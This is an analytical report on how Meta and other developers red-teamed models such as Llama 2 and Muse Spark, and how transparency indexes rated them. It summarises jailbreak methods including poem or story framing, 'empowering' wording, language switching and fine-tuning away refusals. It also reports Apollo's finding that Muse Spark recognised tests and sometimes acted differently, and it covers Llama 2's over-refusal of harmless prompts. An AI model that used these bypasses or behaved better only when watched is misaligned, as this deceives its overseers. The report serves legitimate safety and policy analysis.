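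The paper does not break down the total number of testers into employees, contractors and vendors' staff, so three hundred of them could have been employees, or only fifty. Even a large number of contractors and vendors' staff would not have made the testing independent.

Meta employees probably ran the exercise. The paper's acknowledgements thank "our large internal red team" and name 18 organisers, four of whom also co-wrote the paper. InfoconDB's speaker biographies for a later talk, *Taming the Beast*, list two others, Ivan Evtimov and Joanna Bitton, as Meta employees. The acknowledgements don't name an outside testing organisation.

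In its launch announcement, Meta (2023) wrote that it had "commissioned third parties" to attack the chat models and find weaknesses. It did not name them either, but they were presumably the vendors mentioned in the paper. The announcement also lists supporters of the release, including companies that had given Meta early feedback and were keen to build products with Llama 2. These companies seem more like Google's trusted testers than a red team.

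In October 2023, Meta described its safety work for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Meta (2023) again mentioned contract workers and vendors, but the only outside exercise it identified was the public red-teaming event at DEF CON. That event took place in August, after anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download the weights. Meta would have had good reason to mention any independent group that tested Llama 2 before July, so the omission suggests, but does not prove, that no such group did.

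### How the red teams worked

Meta gave each participant definitions of the risks and a handful of examples of risky conversations. It then assigned them to a subteam, which concentrated on one type of harm or one style of attack. The harms included:

- planning crimes
- human trafficking
- controlled substances
- sexually explicit content
- unqualified medical or financial advice
- violations of privacy

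The testers' attacks included hypothetical questions, misspelt requests and long conversations that might make the model less likely to refuse. After each conversation, the tester labelled the type of risk and rated its degree on a five-point scale.

Dividing the work like this meant Meta could make sure that somebody spent time on human trafficking, even if few people would have chosen it. Anthropic couldn't be sure of such coverage because it let its crowdworkers choose their own targets. However, a team with assigned categories may pay less attention to harms outside those categories.

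Touvron and colleagues give examples of what the testers found. Early versions often gave harmful answers without any sign that they were harmful. Slightly later ones would call the content inappropriate and then provide it anyway. Testers could also get past a refusal by adding an odd requirement, asking for a song, story or poem, or wrapping the request in "positive, progressive, and empowering" language. The paper reports that the latest models no longer gave harmful answers after a warning, but it gives no separate results for the methods of getting past refusals.

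### From attacks to training

After each exercise, Meta analysed the conversations by length, type of risk and severity. It used the general lessons to plan further safety training and added some of the conversations to the training data. This could help later versions resist attacks similar to those that had succeeded.

Meta trained the model on hostile prompts, though the paper doesn't report how many of them came from the red teams. Hired annotators first wrote prompts that they thought would provoke a harmful answer, along with a safe answer for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, so Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The annotators then picked the safest of several answers to a hostile prompt, and Meta used their choices to train a reward model that scored how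 safe an answer was.

Meta also put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts. The answers were usually safer, and Meta trained the model to give them without the instruction. Sometimes the instruction made a good answer vague, so Meta kept the new answer only if the reward model scored it higher than the original.

One of the paper's examples resembles the senators' complaint about LLaMA. Asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of Llama 2 wrote one from a traveller who claimed to have been robbed, while the final version refused.

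The safety training also made Llama 2 sometimes refuse harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Llama 2 wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the training "goes too far" in some cases.

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher with early access to the paper, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that the safety evaluations took up almost half of it. He thought the results had gaps but were a step in the right direction. Meta explained its methods in more detail than Google had for Bard, and it published some failure rates, which Google had refused to do.

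### Weapons tests

The Llama 2 paper covers dangerous capabilities in one sentence. Meta tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Meta promised to continue this testing.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the same account in an interview for Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023). He said the tests had revealed "very marginal" issues that "could easily be mitigated". He argued that Llama 2 was not a "frontier model", a term for the most capable models in risky fields, and called Meta's models "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence.

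Clegg was probably right that Llama 2 added little to the danger. The largest version scored 68.9% on the MMLU exam questions, well below GPT-4, and a model that knows less would usually be less helpful to a weapon-maker. Even GPT-4's answers about weapons had often been too vague or inaccurate to use.

But readers cannot check the word "marginal", because Meta did not explain who ran the tests, what they asked or which version of the model they used. The paper's list of specialists, which may be incomplete, includes no chemist, biologist or nuclear expert. Without such people, the testers would have found it hard to tell a workable procedure from a plausible mistake. OpenAI had described how its testers compared GPT-4 with search engines, so readers could at least judge the method.

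It is also unclear what "mitigated" means. Meta wrote that it had tuned the models to avoid subjects such as bioterrorism and to reduce any ability to help with them. Training a chat model to refuse is useful, but it does not necessarily remove the knowledge from the model, and people who download the weights can train it further.

### Testing in English

The red teams looked only for harmful answers in English, but they wrote some prompts in other languages because switching languages was a well-known way around a model's defences.

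Meta acknowledged this limitation, describing Llama 2 as intended for use in English and warning that its performance in other languages was "fragile". Most of the training text was in English, so the model was probably less able to help users in Spanish or Hindi, including with harmful requests. Its safety training may also have been weaker in those languages, and Meta's red teaming can't show which effect was larger. According to Meta's *Open Source*, the company widened its testing when it added languages to a later model, Llama 3.1.

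### How Meta measured its progress

Meta's red teams attacked new versions of the model over several months. To see whether the versions were improving, Meta calculated a number that it called robustness and wrote as γ, the Greek letter gamma. It is the average number of prompts that each person created per hour that would get a violating answer, meaning one that broke Meta's safety rules:

γ = violating prompts ÷ (number of people × hours each person worked)

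Despite the name, a lower γ means a more robust model. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the smallest in the family, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and training. Suppose that 20 people attack the model for five hours each, which makes 100 person-hours:

| | γ | Violating prompts in 100 person-hours | Average time for one person to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.8 | 180 | 33 minutes |
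| After | 0.45 | 45 | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The later version was therefore four times as hard to attack by this measure, but a determined person could still expect to get a forbidden answer in an afternoon. Meta did not publish γ for its larger chat models, so it is unclear whether they improved as much.

Meta also tested each new version on the prompts that had drawn violating answers in earlier exercises. On average, 90% of them no longer worked.

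The 90% figure measures whether Meta had fixed old faults. It is weak evidence about new attacks, because Meta had trained the model on conversations from the same exercises. The model may have learned to recognise particular prompts, or a style of prompt, without becoming much safer in general. Google's test of LaMDA had a similar weakness, though Google had kept its test conversations out of the training data. A new version of Llama 2 could resist 90% of the old attacks while testers found new ones as quickly as before, but the fall in γ suggests this did not happen with the smallest model.

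### What the two numbers leave out

Neither number reflects severity. A rude poem and a working recipe for a nerve agent would each count as one violating answer, so both numbers would improve if training eliminated a hundred rude poems but left the recipe. Meta's testers rated the degree of risk in every conversation, which would have allowed a better measure, but Meta did not publish those ratings.

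Rare failures hardly affect the numbers either. Suppose red teamers would discover a particular attack only once in 10,000 person-hours. A team working for 100 person-hours would have about a 1% chance of finding it, and doing so would barely change γ. But if attackers of similar skill spent a million hours on the released model, they would find it about 100 times. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they used red teaming partly because even very infrequent failures can cause noticeable problems. They did not say how many hours the red teams worked, so readers can't estimate how rare a failure would have to be for the teams to miss it.

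Both numbers also depend on who the testers are. The paper defines γ for a particular set of experts, and a more skilled group would probably get a higher figure from the same model. The same group's figure could also fall because the testers ran out of ideas, or rise because they learned from earlier rounds. An attacker with a new technique, or with software that tries thousands of prompts automatically, may do much better than any of these testers.

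Deciding what counts as a violation is also a problem. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran an automated attack on Llama 2's smallest chat model and a later Llama model, using 520 harmful requests for each. Eight automatic evaluators then classified all 1,040 answers. Their verdicts differed on 112 answers, and their estimates of the attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some counted almost any answer that was not a refusal as a success, while others required the answer to be harmful. A human labeller judged that the attack had worked on 4.2% of the requests to Llama 2.

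That low rate suggests that Meta's safety training worked fairly well against this attack. But Wan and colleagues also found that two of the evaluators disagreed about which Llama model was more vulnerable. Meta's γ also depends on its own rules about what is harmful. Comparing γ between two versions of Llama 2 makes sense if Meta applied the rules consistently, but comparing it with another company's failure rate does not.

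A model that refused every request would score perfectly on both measures, so they need to be read alongside the rate of false refusals. Both measures are also for the chat models. Meta's announcement mentions red teaming only for the fine-tuned versions, although the company released the base models on the same day. The paper reports automatic tests of the base models. On a set of prompts about minority groups, the largest base model gave toxic answers 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Meta told users of the base models to be particularly cautious, and asked developers to test any product they built with Llama 2. In December 2023 it began to offer tools for this under the name Purple Llama, according to Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023).

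### The model Meta held back

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, but released only three. In a footnote to the Llama 2 paper, Meta said it was delaying the 34-billion-parameter model because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team" it. This is the clearest documented case from these years in which one of the four companies delayed a language model because testing was incomplete.

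Meta had also asked people to judge the chat models' answers to roughly 2,000 hostile prompts on another five-point scale, on which the two lowest ratings counted as violations. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided. The 34-billion-parameter chat model violated the rules in 4.45% of cases, compared with 3.88% for Falcon, a competing open model whose short answers gave it fewer chances to say something harmful. The Llama model's rate on the automatic test of toxic language was only 0.02%. Meta evidently thought such scores were not enough without red teaming.

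Meta's standard for testing Llama 2 was stricter than the one OpenAI applied to GPT-4, which OpenAI released without waiting for ARC to test the final version. Meta also had more reason to finish its tests before releasing the model, because it could not recall the weights afterward.

However, the delay did Meta little harm. It launched the rest of the family on the same day, including the more capable 70-billion-parameter model, so customers could still choose a more powerful model or a cheaper one. Meta seems to have kept to its launch date and left out the model that was not ready. If it had postponed the whole launch, or withheld the 70-billion-parameter model, because of an unfinished test, that would be much stronger evidence of testing's power.

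In the footnote, Meta also attributes the delay to a lack of time rather than a bad result. The wording suggests that Meta had some minimum amount of red teaming in mind, but the paper does not define "sufficiently" or give a value of γ that a model had to reach. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the three released models met a standard or had only received more red teaming. They also can't rule out that the delayed model did badly in its first red teaming and that Meta needed time to fix it.

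The paper also does not explain who decided on the delay. The red team's organisers may have insisted on it, or managers may have chosen it themselves. Either way, the decision was internal, and there is no sign that the contractors and vendors had any say in it.

Meta has said that it sometimes decides against a release altogether instead of delaying it. Clegg told Axios in 2023 that the company did not automatically publish its models' weights. In a submission to the US government, Meta (2024) wrote that it had "at times elected not to release tools" because it considered the risks too high.

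## What testing before release can show when a model's weights are published

Two models with the same score on a safety test can carry different risks if one company keeps its model's weights private and the other publishes them. Suppose testers miss a prompt that gets a chat model to explain how to make a toxin, and someone reports it three weeks after the release. A company that hosts the model can block the prompt, search its records for people who used it and ban them, or withdraw the model. If the company has published the weights, the prompt will keep working on every downloaded copy.

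People who download a model can also change it. They can leave out any filters the developer recommends, or train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. A developer that hosts its model mainly needs to know how the whole system behaves with its safeguards on. A developer that plans to publish the weights also needs to know what the model could do for someone who had removed those safeguards.

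### What Llama 2's tests still support

Because Meta published Llama 2's base models as well as the chat models, anyone who wanted a version that had never learned to refuse could simply download one. Researchers soon showed that people could also remove the chat models' safety training cheaply. This leaves Meta's tests supporting some claims much better than others:

| Claim about Llama 2 | Do Meta's tests support it? |
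|---|---|
| The smallest chat model became harder to attack during development | Yes. Testers took about four times as long to find each violating prompt |
| The unmodified chat models seldom give harmful answers to ordinary users writing in English | Probably, since most hostile prompts failed too |
| A product built on a chat model is safe | Only partly. The product's developer can change how the model behaves |
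| The base models refuse harmful requests | No. Meta reported red teaming only for the chat models |
| A modified Llama 2 gives little help with weapons | Weakly. Meta described its weapons tests in one sentence |

Most people who download a chat model don't want to make it more dangerous, so safety training that works on the unmodified version can still prevent a good deal of accidental harm. Test results for that version also stay valid longer than those for a hosted model, because the downloaded file stays the same while a company can change a hosted model at any time.

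Meta could not reverse the release of Llama 2's weights, which made its claim about weapons the most important one, yet it gave the least evidence for that claim. Someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse. If that version still can't give useful help with weapons, the result is reassuring for any version people run, unless further training could teach the model what it lacked. It is unclear whether Llama 2's testers had such a version.

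OpenAI took a more direct approach with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. It trained the model further, as an attacker might, to see whether the model could reach the company's "High" danger thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. METR (2025) reviewed the method, partly from an early draft of OpenAI's paper, but did not try to fully assess the model's abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI tested for the right risk, though a determined attacker might train the model for longer or with better data.

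### Meta's argument for openness

Meta argues that publishing weights makes AI safer, partly because many outsiders can then study a model and help manage its risks. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) credits the release of OPT and the first LLaMA with prompting research on conversational safety, reducing bias and why models make things up.

Meta also argues that openness stops a few companies from controlling AI. Zuckerberg called "balance of power" the foundation of safety in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Testing can show whether outsiders do find faults in open models, but it can't settle the argument about control.

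The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, provided a useful case on 25 October 2023, 14 weeks after Llama 2's release. With the non-profit Humane Intelligence, it asked 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science to get scientific falsehoods out of the model. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes four roles, of which each student played two:

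- **Good Samaritan:** spreads misinformation by mistake while trying to help.
- **Profiteer:** wants to make money, for instance from an unproven product.
- **Attention hacker:** enjoys causing disruption or strong reactions.
- **Coordinated influence operator:** runs a disinformation campaign to advance an agenda.

Scientists helped design the tasks. One suggested a task about the herbicide glyphosate, to see whether the model would pick out only the neutral or positive results from a large and disputed literature.

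In two hours the students submitted more than 260 answers, most of which contained apparent misinformation. Llama 2 generally refused to repeat familiar falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change, but it did worse on more specific subjects. When a student asked for an advert for an imaginary clean fuel made from oil, its answer cited a nonexistent study in which the fuel cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 80%. Another answer denied that long COVID existed. Students were more successful at eliciting misinformation when they played people who meant to mislead than when they played Good Samaritans.

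The exercise supports Meta's view that outsiders can find faults its own testers missed. According to the Royal Society, the students' scientific knowledge helped expose specific weaknesses in the safeguards, and a layperson could easily have trusted the model's scholarly tone. But the 260 answers cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because students submitted conversations once they thought they had succeeded. The organisers also did not test another model for comparison.

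The exercise is better evidence for outside testing than for open weights. The students only typed prompts and read answers, which a company can allow without publishing the weights. Visitors to the DEF CON event had done the same that August with models from several developers.

### When outsiders find a fault too late

Llama 2 had been public for three months when the students met. By early December, Meta had counted more than 100 million downloads of its Llama models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that copies of an open-weight model spread quickly. Meta could use the students' findings to improve its next model, but it could not correct the copies that people already had.

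How much this matters depends on whether the person running the model wants the fault fixed. A company whose health app gives bad advice about long Covid will probably install a better version, but someone who uses Llama 2 to write fraudulent adverts has no reason to and can keep using the old one. Meta's argument is therefore fairly strong for accidents and much weaker for deliberate misuse.

Meta could have got some of the benefits of openness earlier by sharing Llama 2's weights with outside experts before publishing them. The weights might have leaked, as the first LLaMA's did within days of Meta offering it to researchers. But Meta was going to publish Llama 2 anyway, so a leak a few months early would have harmed it less than usual, and a small group with confidentiality agreements would have been easier to control.

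### Researchers who need permission

When a model is closed, the company can fix the faults that outside researchers find, but it can also stop them from looking. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of leading AI companies banned much of this work, including attempts to get around safeguards. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Some companies had special access programmes, but applicants without connections might never get a reply.

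The risk of losing an account affected which models people studied. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent research concentrated on OpenAI's models, which were powerful and widely used, and on Meta's, which researchers could attack on their own computers without that risk. This finding is based on informal discussions among people who had mostly gone ahead with such research, so it may understate how many others the rules deterred. It is still probably the best evidence for Meta's side of the argument, because the advantage comes from the published weights.

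Meta still reserved the right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, and could revoke permission to use Llama 2. It would be difficult to enforce a revocation against someone with a private copy, but a university might not want to take the risk.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises:

- **A legal safe harbor:** the company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting faults.
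- **A technical safe harbor:** the company would try not to penalise their accounts. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

Attackers might pose as researchers, but the proposal would make legal protection depend on how people behaved, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal.

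The proposal covered only models that companies had already released. It would have let researchers attack GPT-4 with less fear of losing their accounts, and OpenAI could then have fixed the flaws they found. But researchers would still have needed an invitation to test a model before its launch, whether or not the company planned to publish the weights.

### Purple Llama

On 7 December 2023, almost five months after releasing Llama 2, Meta launched Purple Llama, a set of safety tools for developers building on open models. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) explains that the name combines the red of attacking teams with the blue of defending ones. The first two tools were CyberSec Eval, which tests how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks, and Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers so that developers can block risky ones.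 Meta advised developers to check all of the main model's inputs and outputs.

Meta's first results with CyberSec Eval showed "meaningful cybersecurity risks" of both kinds in language models. These results would have been more useful before July, while Meta could still change Llama 2 or delay its release.

The tools moved part of the testing from Meta to its users. In the *Responsible Use Guide*, Meta wrote that developers "are responsible for assessing risks" in the products they build. This makes sense for many everyday harms, because Meta can't know whether someone is building a homework tutor or a customer service line. But few small companies could recruit anywhere near Meta's 350 testers. And a person who wants the model to write malicious code won't use Llama Guard.

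### Llama 3 and Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it published both base and chat models and described red teaming for the chat versions, much as it had with Llama 2. It recommended that users of the base models train them further for their own purposes.

That July, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and gave a much fuller account of its dangerous-capability evaluations. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes a test of whether the model would help people plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack more than the internet would. The test focused on attackers with low or moderate skill and covered several stages of an attack. Experts reviewed the model's answers. Meta also tested whether the model could automate targeted phishing or run cyberattacks by itself. It found no meaningful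 increase in what attackers could do in either area.

Comparing the model with the internet was a clear improvement on the single sentence about Llama 2. Meta said that outside experts helped with the weapons test and the red teaming, but it did not name them or describe any conclusions of their own. It also did not say whether testers had a version of the model that did not refuse requests, or whether anyone had tried training the model to be more dangerous.

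Meta's own staff seem to have led the red teaming. Four of them presented it at DEF CON in August 2024 as the work of the company's "core AI Red Team", according to InfoconDB. They had automated some of their attacks, partly with AI agents that continued an attack over several messages.

Less is known about Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 with only a short model card. It is unclear whether any independent group tested it before release.

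### Muse Spark, a model Meta kept closed

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. It tested the model under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, almost three weeks after the launch, names an independent tester, Apollo Research. Apollo tested a version close to the one Meta launched and found that it recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Such a model may behave better in tests than with real users. Meta investigated and saw an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. A separate outside red team, which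 Meta did not name, found a handful of working jailbreaks. Meta blocked most of them in its Meta AI assistant before the launch.

Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before it added safeguards, and "moderate or lower" afterwards. The safeguards included refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' activity over time. Meta did not test whether an attacker could make the model more dangerous by training it further, because it assumed users would not have the weights.

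That was a reasonable assumption for a hosted model, but the "moderate or lower" rating would not apply if Meta published the same weights, because Meta can't monitor what users do with a model on their own computers, and users could train it to stop refusing requests.

### Meta's return to open weights

In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model derived from Muse Spark that can run on a powerful home computer. Meta's model card, which the software company Unsloth reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, reports tests of the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry. Muse Glimmer did about as well as other open models of its size and worse than a larger one, so Meta thought it unlikely to create new threats. If Meta was right, publishing the model added little risk, because attackers could already download a better one.

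Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks from Muse Spark's ratings instead of rating them from separate tests. Muse Spark was generally more capable and its risks were rated moderate or lower, so Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer's were too. This is plausible, since the cybersecurity rating was based mainly on Muse Spark's limited hacking ability. But Meta was applying a judgement about a hosted model to one that users could retrain.

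Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), it is an open-weight release of Muse Spark 1.2 and came with support for further training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model had extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta published some results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It did not say in the announcement whether the model would still meet the thresholds if someone removed the safety training. This is the most important question about the release because of the earlier "high risk" rating.

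Meta still doesn't publish the weights of all its models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. In September, the company would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

Meta's models have had some independent testing before release, but the clearest example is Apollo's work on Muse Spark, which Meta could still have patched or withdrawn after release. Meta named no outside tester in Muse Glimmer's model card or in its announcement of Muse Spark Open, the two models it cannot withdraw.

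## How independent assessors rated the four developers

Outside assessors can't watch most of the testing at AI companies, so they have mainly rated what the companies disclose. The table applies the five questions to outside testing of five models. For Claude 2, "not disclosed" means not disclosed in Anthropic's launch announcement.

| Model | Who tested? | What access? | When? | Which harms? | What changed? |
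|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More than 50 experts, and ARC | Several versions, including one with few safeguards | Up to seven months before release | Weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda, autonomous replication | What the model refused |
| Claude 2 | Biosecurity experts in 2023; ARC tested an earlier Claude | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Biological risks; autonomous replication (earlier Claude) | Not disclosed |
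| Bard | About 10,000 trusted testers, unnamed | An early version of the product | About six weeks before release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Gemini Ultra | Independent groups, unnamed | Black-box, with some adjustable filters | At most ten weeks with the December checkpoint | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication, societal risks | Not disclosed |
| Llama 2 | Contractors and vendors, number not disclosed | Successive versions of the chat models | Over several months before release | Crime, trafficking, bad medical advice and others; weapons testers not disclosed | Safety training |

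### How the Transparency Index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Stanford University researchers published in October 2023, rates ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. The researchers chose one flagship model from each developer and asked 100 yes-or-no questions about it. Of these, 32 concern the model's ingredients, such as training data, labour and computing power; 33 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 35 concern its distribution and use. Google's flagship was PaLM 2, which Bard was using by then.

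Each answer scored 1 or 0. Two researchers scored every question separately, using only what the developer had made public by 15 September 2023. They agreed on 85% of the 1,000 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to object. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta contested some of their scores, while Google replied without contesting any. The objections raised the scores of the eight companies that made them by an average of only 1.25 points.

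The scores measure openness, not safety. A company generally gets the point even if it says it does not do something. For example, a developer that said it took no steps to reduce its model's risks would get the same point for describing its "mitigations" as one that listed several.

### The scores in October 2023

Fortune (2023) summed up the results by saying that everyone had failed. Meta's Llama 2 scored highest of the ten companies' models, with 54 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48, Google's PaLM 2 scored 40 and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 36. The average for all ten companies was 37.

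| | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total (out of 100)** | 54 | 48 | 40 | 36 |
| Ingredients (out of 32) | 14 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| The model itself (out of 33) | 22 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Distribution and use (out of 35) | 18 | 21 | 19 | 16 |
| **Points for third-party evaluation** | | | | |
| Capabilities | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

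Meta scored higher than OpenAI because of the questions about what went into building the models. It had disclosed the size of Llama 2's training data and the energy use and carbon emissions of the training, while OpenAI had disclosed none of these for GPT-4. These disclosures, though useful, are unrelated to who tested the model.

The companies rank differently on the three questions about third-party evaluation, which are much more relevant to external testing. OpenAI got two points, Anthropic got one although its total was the lowest of the four, and Meta, which had the highest total, got none.

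### What earned a point for outside evaluation

The GPT-4 scoring notes in *OpenAI*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), explain the rule for evaluations of capabilities and risks. A third party "significantly or fully independent" of the developer must have evaluated the model, the results must be public, and the developer's own documents must mention them.

OpenAI got its point for risks because of ARC's test of autonomous replication. Anthropic probably got its point for the same kind of work, since ARC had also published its conclusions about Claude. OpenAI got its point for capabilities because outside contractors had helped evaluate GPT-4 on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, and the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre had given it the bar exam.

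None of the ten companies got the point for mitigations, which depended on whether third parties can evaluate a model's safeguards, not on whether anyone has done so.

A point for capabilities or risks shows that some outside evaluation took place, but it is a poor guide to the evaluation's quality. OpenAI got a full point for ARC's work even though ARC had not tested the released version, and it would have got the same point if ARC had tested that version thoroughly. The researchers also counted contractors as independent for the exams, which is generous because contractors usually have little independence.

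The rule also has no condition about timing, so a developer can get the point for an evaluation that outsiders carried out months after release, too late to affect the launch. A developer normally gets no point if the results stay private, even if an independent group tested the model for weeks before release. The researchers may accept a reason for withholding part of an evaluation.

The Index also scores whether third parties can evaluate a model's limitations, meaning what it cannot do. All four companies got this point because outsiders could use their models and the usage rules did not forbid such research, whether or not anyone had done any. However, companies' terms of service often banned researchers from attacking the models' safeguards.

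Meta and OpenAI also tied on the wider set of seven questions about risks, with four points each. Meta got two of its points for evaluating unintentional harms, such as bias and toxic language, in a way that others could repeat. OpenAI got neither of those points, because it had not described its test prompts in enough detail, but it did get the point for ARC's work. No company got the point for rigorously evaluating deliberate misuse. The researchers judged OpenAI's published evaluation of misuse neither quantitative nor rigorous enough, and Llama 2 did not get the point either, although 350 people had red-teamed it for Meta.

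The individual answers are therefore more useful than the totals for learning about outside testing, but readers still have to look up the test behind each point.

### What Google and Meta told the British government

The British government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. Google DeepMind (2023) replied that its evaluations of released language models focused on content safety, fairness and inclusion. It was still developing evaluations of dangerous capabilities in biosecurity, persuasion, cybersecurity and autonomous replication. The reply was clearer than Google's accounts of Bard's launch and suggests that the company released PaLM 2 before finishing these dangerous-capability evaluations.

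Google DeepMind thought current models were unlikely to need the extra precautions it was preparing for future ones. That may well have been right for PaLM 2, but the evaluations were meant to provide the evidence for such judgements.

The reply says outside experts advised on particular risks, as they had before the release of a database of protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system. Other outsiders helped check whether the new evaluations were broad enough. The company was also working with the government's Frontier AI Taskforce to give selected researchers access to models. The company's internal Responsibility and Safety Council recommended whether to go ahead with a model.

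Much of Google's reply concerned plans, and advising on a risk is different from testing a model for it. But Google did carry out some of those plans when independent groups tested Gemini Ultra for risks in cybersecurity and autonomous replication, two of the subjects on Google's list.

Meta's statement for the summit described a narrower role for outsiders and identified only one outside exercise, the DEF CON event. Both companies were describing their own practices, so the statements are better evidence of what they thought worth telling a government than of how well they tested.

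### The 2024 edition

In May 2024, the Stanford researchers and their colleagues repeated the Index with the same 100 questions, but asked the companies to submit their own reports instead of searching for public information (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Fourteen did so, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. In these reports, companies disclosed information for the first time on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounted for much of the increase.

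OpenAI, which the researchers again judged on GPT-4, gained only one point overall and kept its points for outside evaluation of capabilities and risks. Changes in the scores for groups of questions show what happened at the other companies:

- **Capabilities:** Anthropic, now judged on Claude 3, and Meta, still judged on Llama 2, both reached five points out of five, so both must have gained the point for third-party evaluation. Google, now judged on Gemini Ultra, stayed at four.
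- **Risks:** Anthropic rose from two points out of seven to six. Google and Meta each gained one point, for totals of three and five.
- **Mitigations:** none of the four companies' totals changed.

Meta gained a new point for capabilities on the Index either because outsiders evaluated Llama 2 after its release in July 2023 or because Meta reported an evaluation that the researchers had not counted before. Either would make Meta more transparent, but would not change the independence of the pre-release testing.

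The longer edition of *Gemini*, dated 2 April 2024, described the independent groups' work on Gemini Ultra while companies were still discussing their scores with the researchers. But Google published none of the groups' findings, so under the Index's rule the work would not normally have earned Google the point for outside evaluation of risks, however independent the groups were.

Assessors can also miss testing that a company has disclosed. One online critic argued in 2024 that AI companies were barely using external evaluators. A reader then pointed to page 71 of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro report, which described outside groups testing the model for several weeks. The critic apologised for missing it and promised to correct the assessment. The correction was fair to Google but did not answer the broader complaint about the industry. Bommasani and colleagues raise a related doubt about their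 own first edition, asking whether information is transparent if people can find it only through a long, systematic search.

### The 2025 edition

The average score fell to about 41 in December 2025, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All four developers lost points compared with 2024:

| Developer | Change in total score, 2024 to 2025 |
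|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |

The 2025 ranking nearly reversed that of 2023. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, and OpenAI disclosed only two items that Anthropic did not, one on rewards for reporting bugs and one on data retention.

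Part of the fall may come from the questions, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues had changed substantially, adding ones about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. But the researchers also found that companies had in some cases stopped disclosing things they once disclosed.

Small differences in wording can still decide whether a company gets a point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired its training data, while Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic 1. Both companies listed public material from the internet, data from third parties, and contributions from users and workers. Anthropic was more specific and described how its software collects web pages.

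The researchers found that developers usually evaluated their flagship models extensively but explained too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the work. Only some companies let third parties evaluate models before release.

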